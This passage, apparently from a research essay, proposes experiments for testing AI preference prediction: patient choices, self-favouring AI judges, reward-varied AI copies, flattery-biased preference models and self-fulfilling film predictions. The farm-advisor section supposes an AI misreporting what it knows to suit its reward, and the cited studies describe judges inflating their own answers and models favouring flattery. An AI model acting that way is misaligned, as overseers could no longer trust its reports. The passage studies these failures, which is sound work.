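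The test should also use treatments that medical facts alone can't decide between. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically best, and the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. If one treatment were obviously best, an AI could predict the patient's choice correctly without knowing anything about the patient.

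*The Value Sensitivity Gap* shows why the AI's own leaning matters here. The four models it tested made different recommendations by default. All of them changed their recommendations when they learned what the patient valued, but the share of changes in the direction those values implied ranged from 62.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, so testers need to measure how those values affect an AI's recommendations and can't rely on its statement that it has considered them.

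Patients' answers aren't a perfect standard either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so an AI that predicts what patients will say in six months shouldn't be expected to be right every time. Researchers could ask the patients twice and compare the AI's accuracy with how often patients give the same answer both times. If the AI came close to that rate, even for patients with unusual wishes, and predicted better than the patients' relatives, the result would be hard to reconcile with the analogy.

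When the patient is a child, it is less clear that others should follow even a correct prediction. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that others should follow that decision. The claim rests partly on respect for a patient who used to make her own decisions, which a young child never did. Testing can only check predictions of what the child would have decided. It would work best with neutral questions about choices that children can make and then experience, such as whether to take a medicine as a syrup or a tablet.

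### Giving the observer a stake

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers a way to measure how a stake in the outcome biases a judge. It studied models that ranked medical answers, including their own. For each answer, it compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by outside judges. If the outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places. A model that ranks its own answers highly because they are good shows no bias, since the outside judges rank them highly too.

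To adapt this, researchers could train three copies of an AI to advise a farm, rewarding one when the farm spent less on litter, another when it spent more, and the third equally in either case. All three would see the same records of hens' behaviour and predict the hens' next choices. If the first copy predicted less interest in litter than the others, its reward must have changed its answer. Researchers would still need to check whether it had misread the hens or was misreporting what it knew, perhaps by rewarding it only for accurate predictions in a later round. If all three copies agreed from the start, the idea that training can produce convenient beliefs would lose support.

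Ordinary training may already give AI systems this kind of bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as flattery, padding and vagueness, and compared their effects on preference models' ratings with their effects on people's. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models predicted tastes that people didn't have. But the study didn't vary what the models were rewarded for, so it doesn't show that a stake caused the error.

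### Showing the target the guess

An AI's prediction can come true because people hear it. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups before they choose a film. One group would hear no prediction, another would hear the AI's real prediction, and the last would hear the opposite prediction presented as the AI's own.

Suppose 50% of people choose a drama when told nothing, but 65% do when told "we think you'd like a drama". An AI that guesses drama for everyone will be right 50% of the time if it keeps its guess to itself and 65% of the time if it announces it. Only the 50% figure measures how well it reads people. If 65% of those told they would like a comedy then choose one, people are following the guess whatever it is. The analogy predicts that an AI will mistake these choices for evidence about people's tastes. That prediction fails if people ignore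 false guesses and choose as they would have anyway, or if the AI allows for its influence when it makes its next predictions.

People can also correct a model's guesses about their preferences if they are shown them. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people could respond in ordinary language to what a model had inferred about their preferences. Their feedback sometimes made the model's predictions more accurate and consistently made people more willing to endorse the result. Some of them may have endorsed it because it was well expressed. Researchers could test how often that happens by showing one group a false description of themselves.
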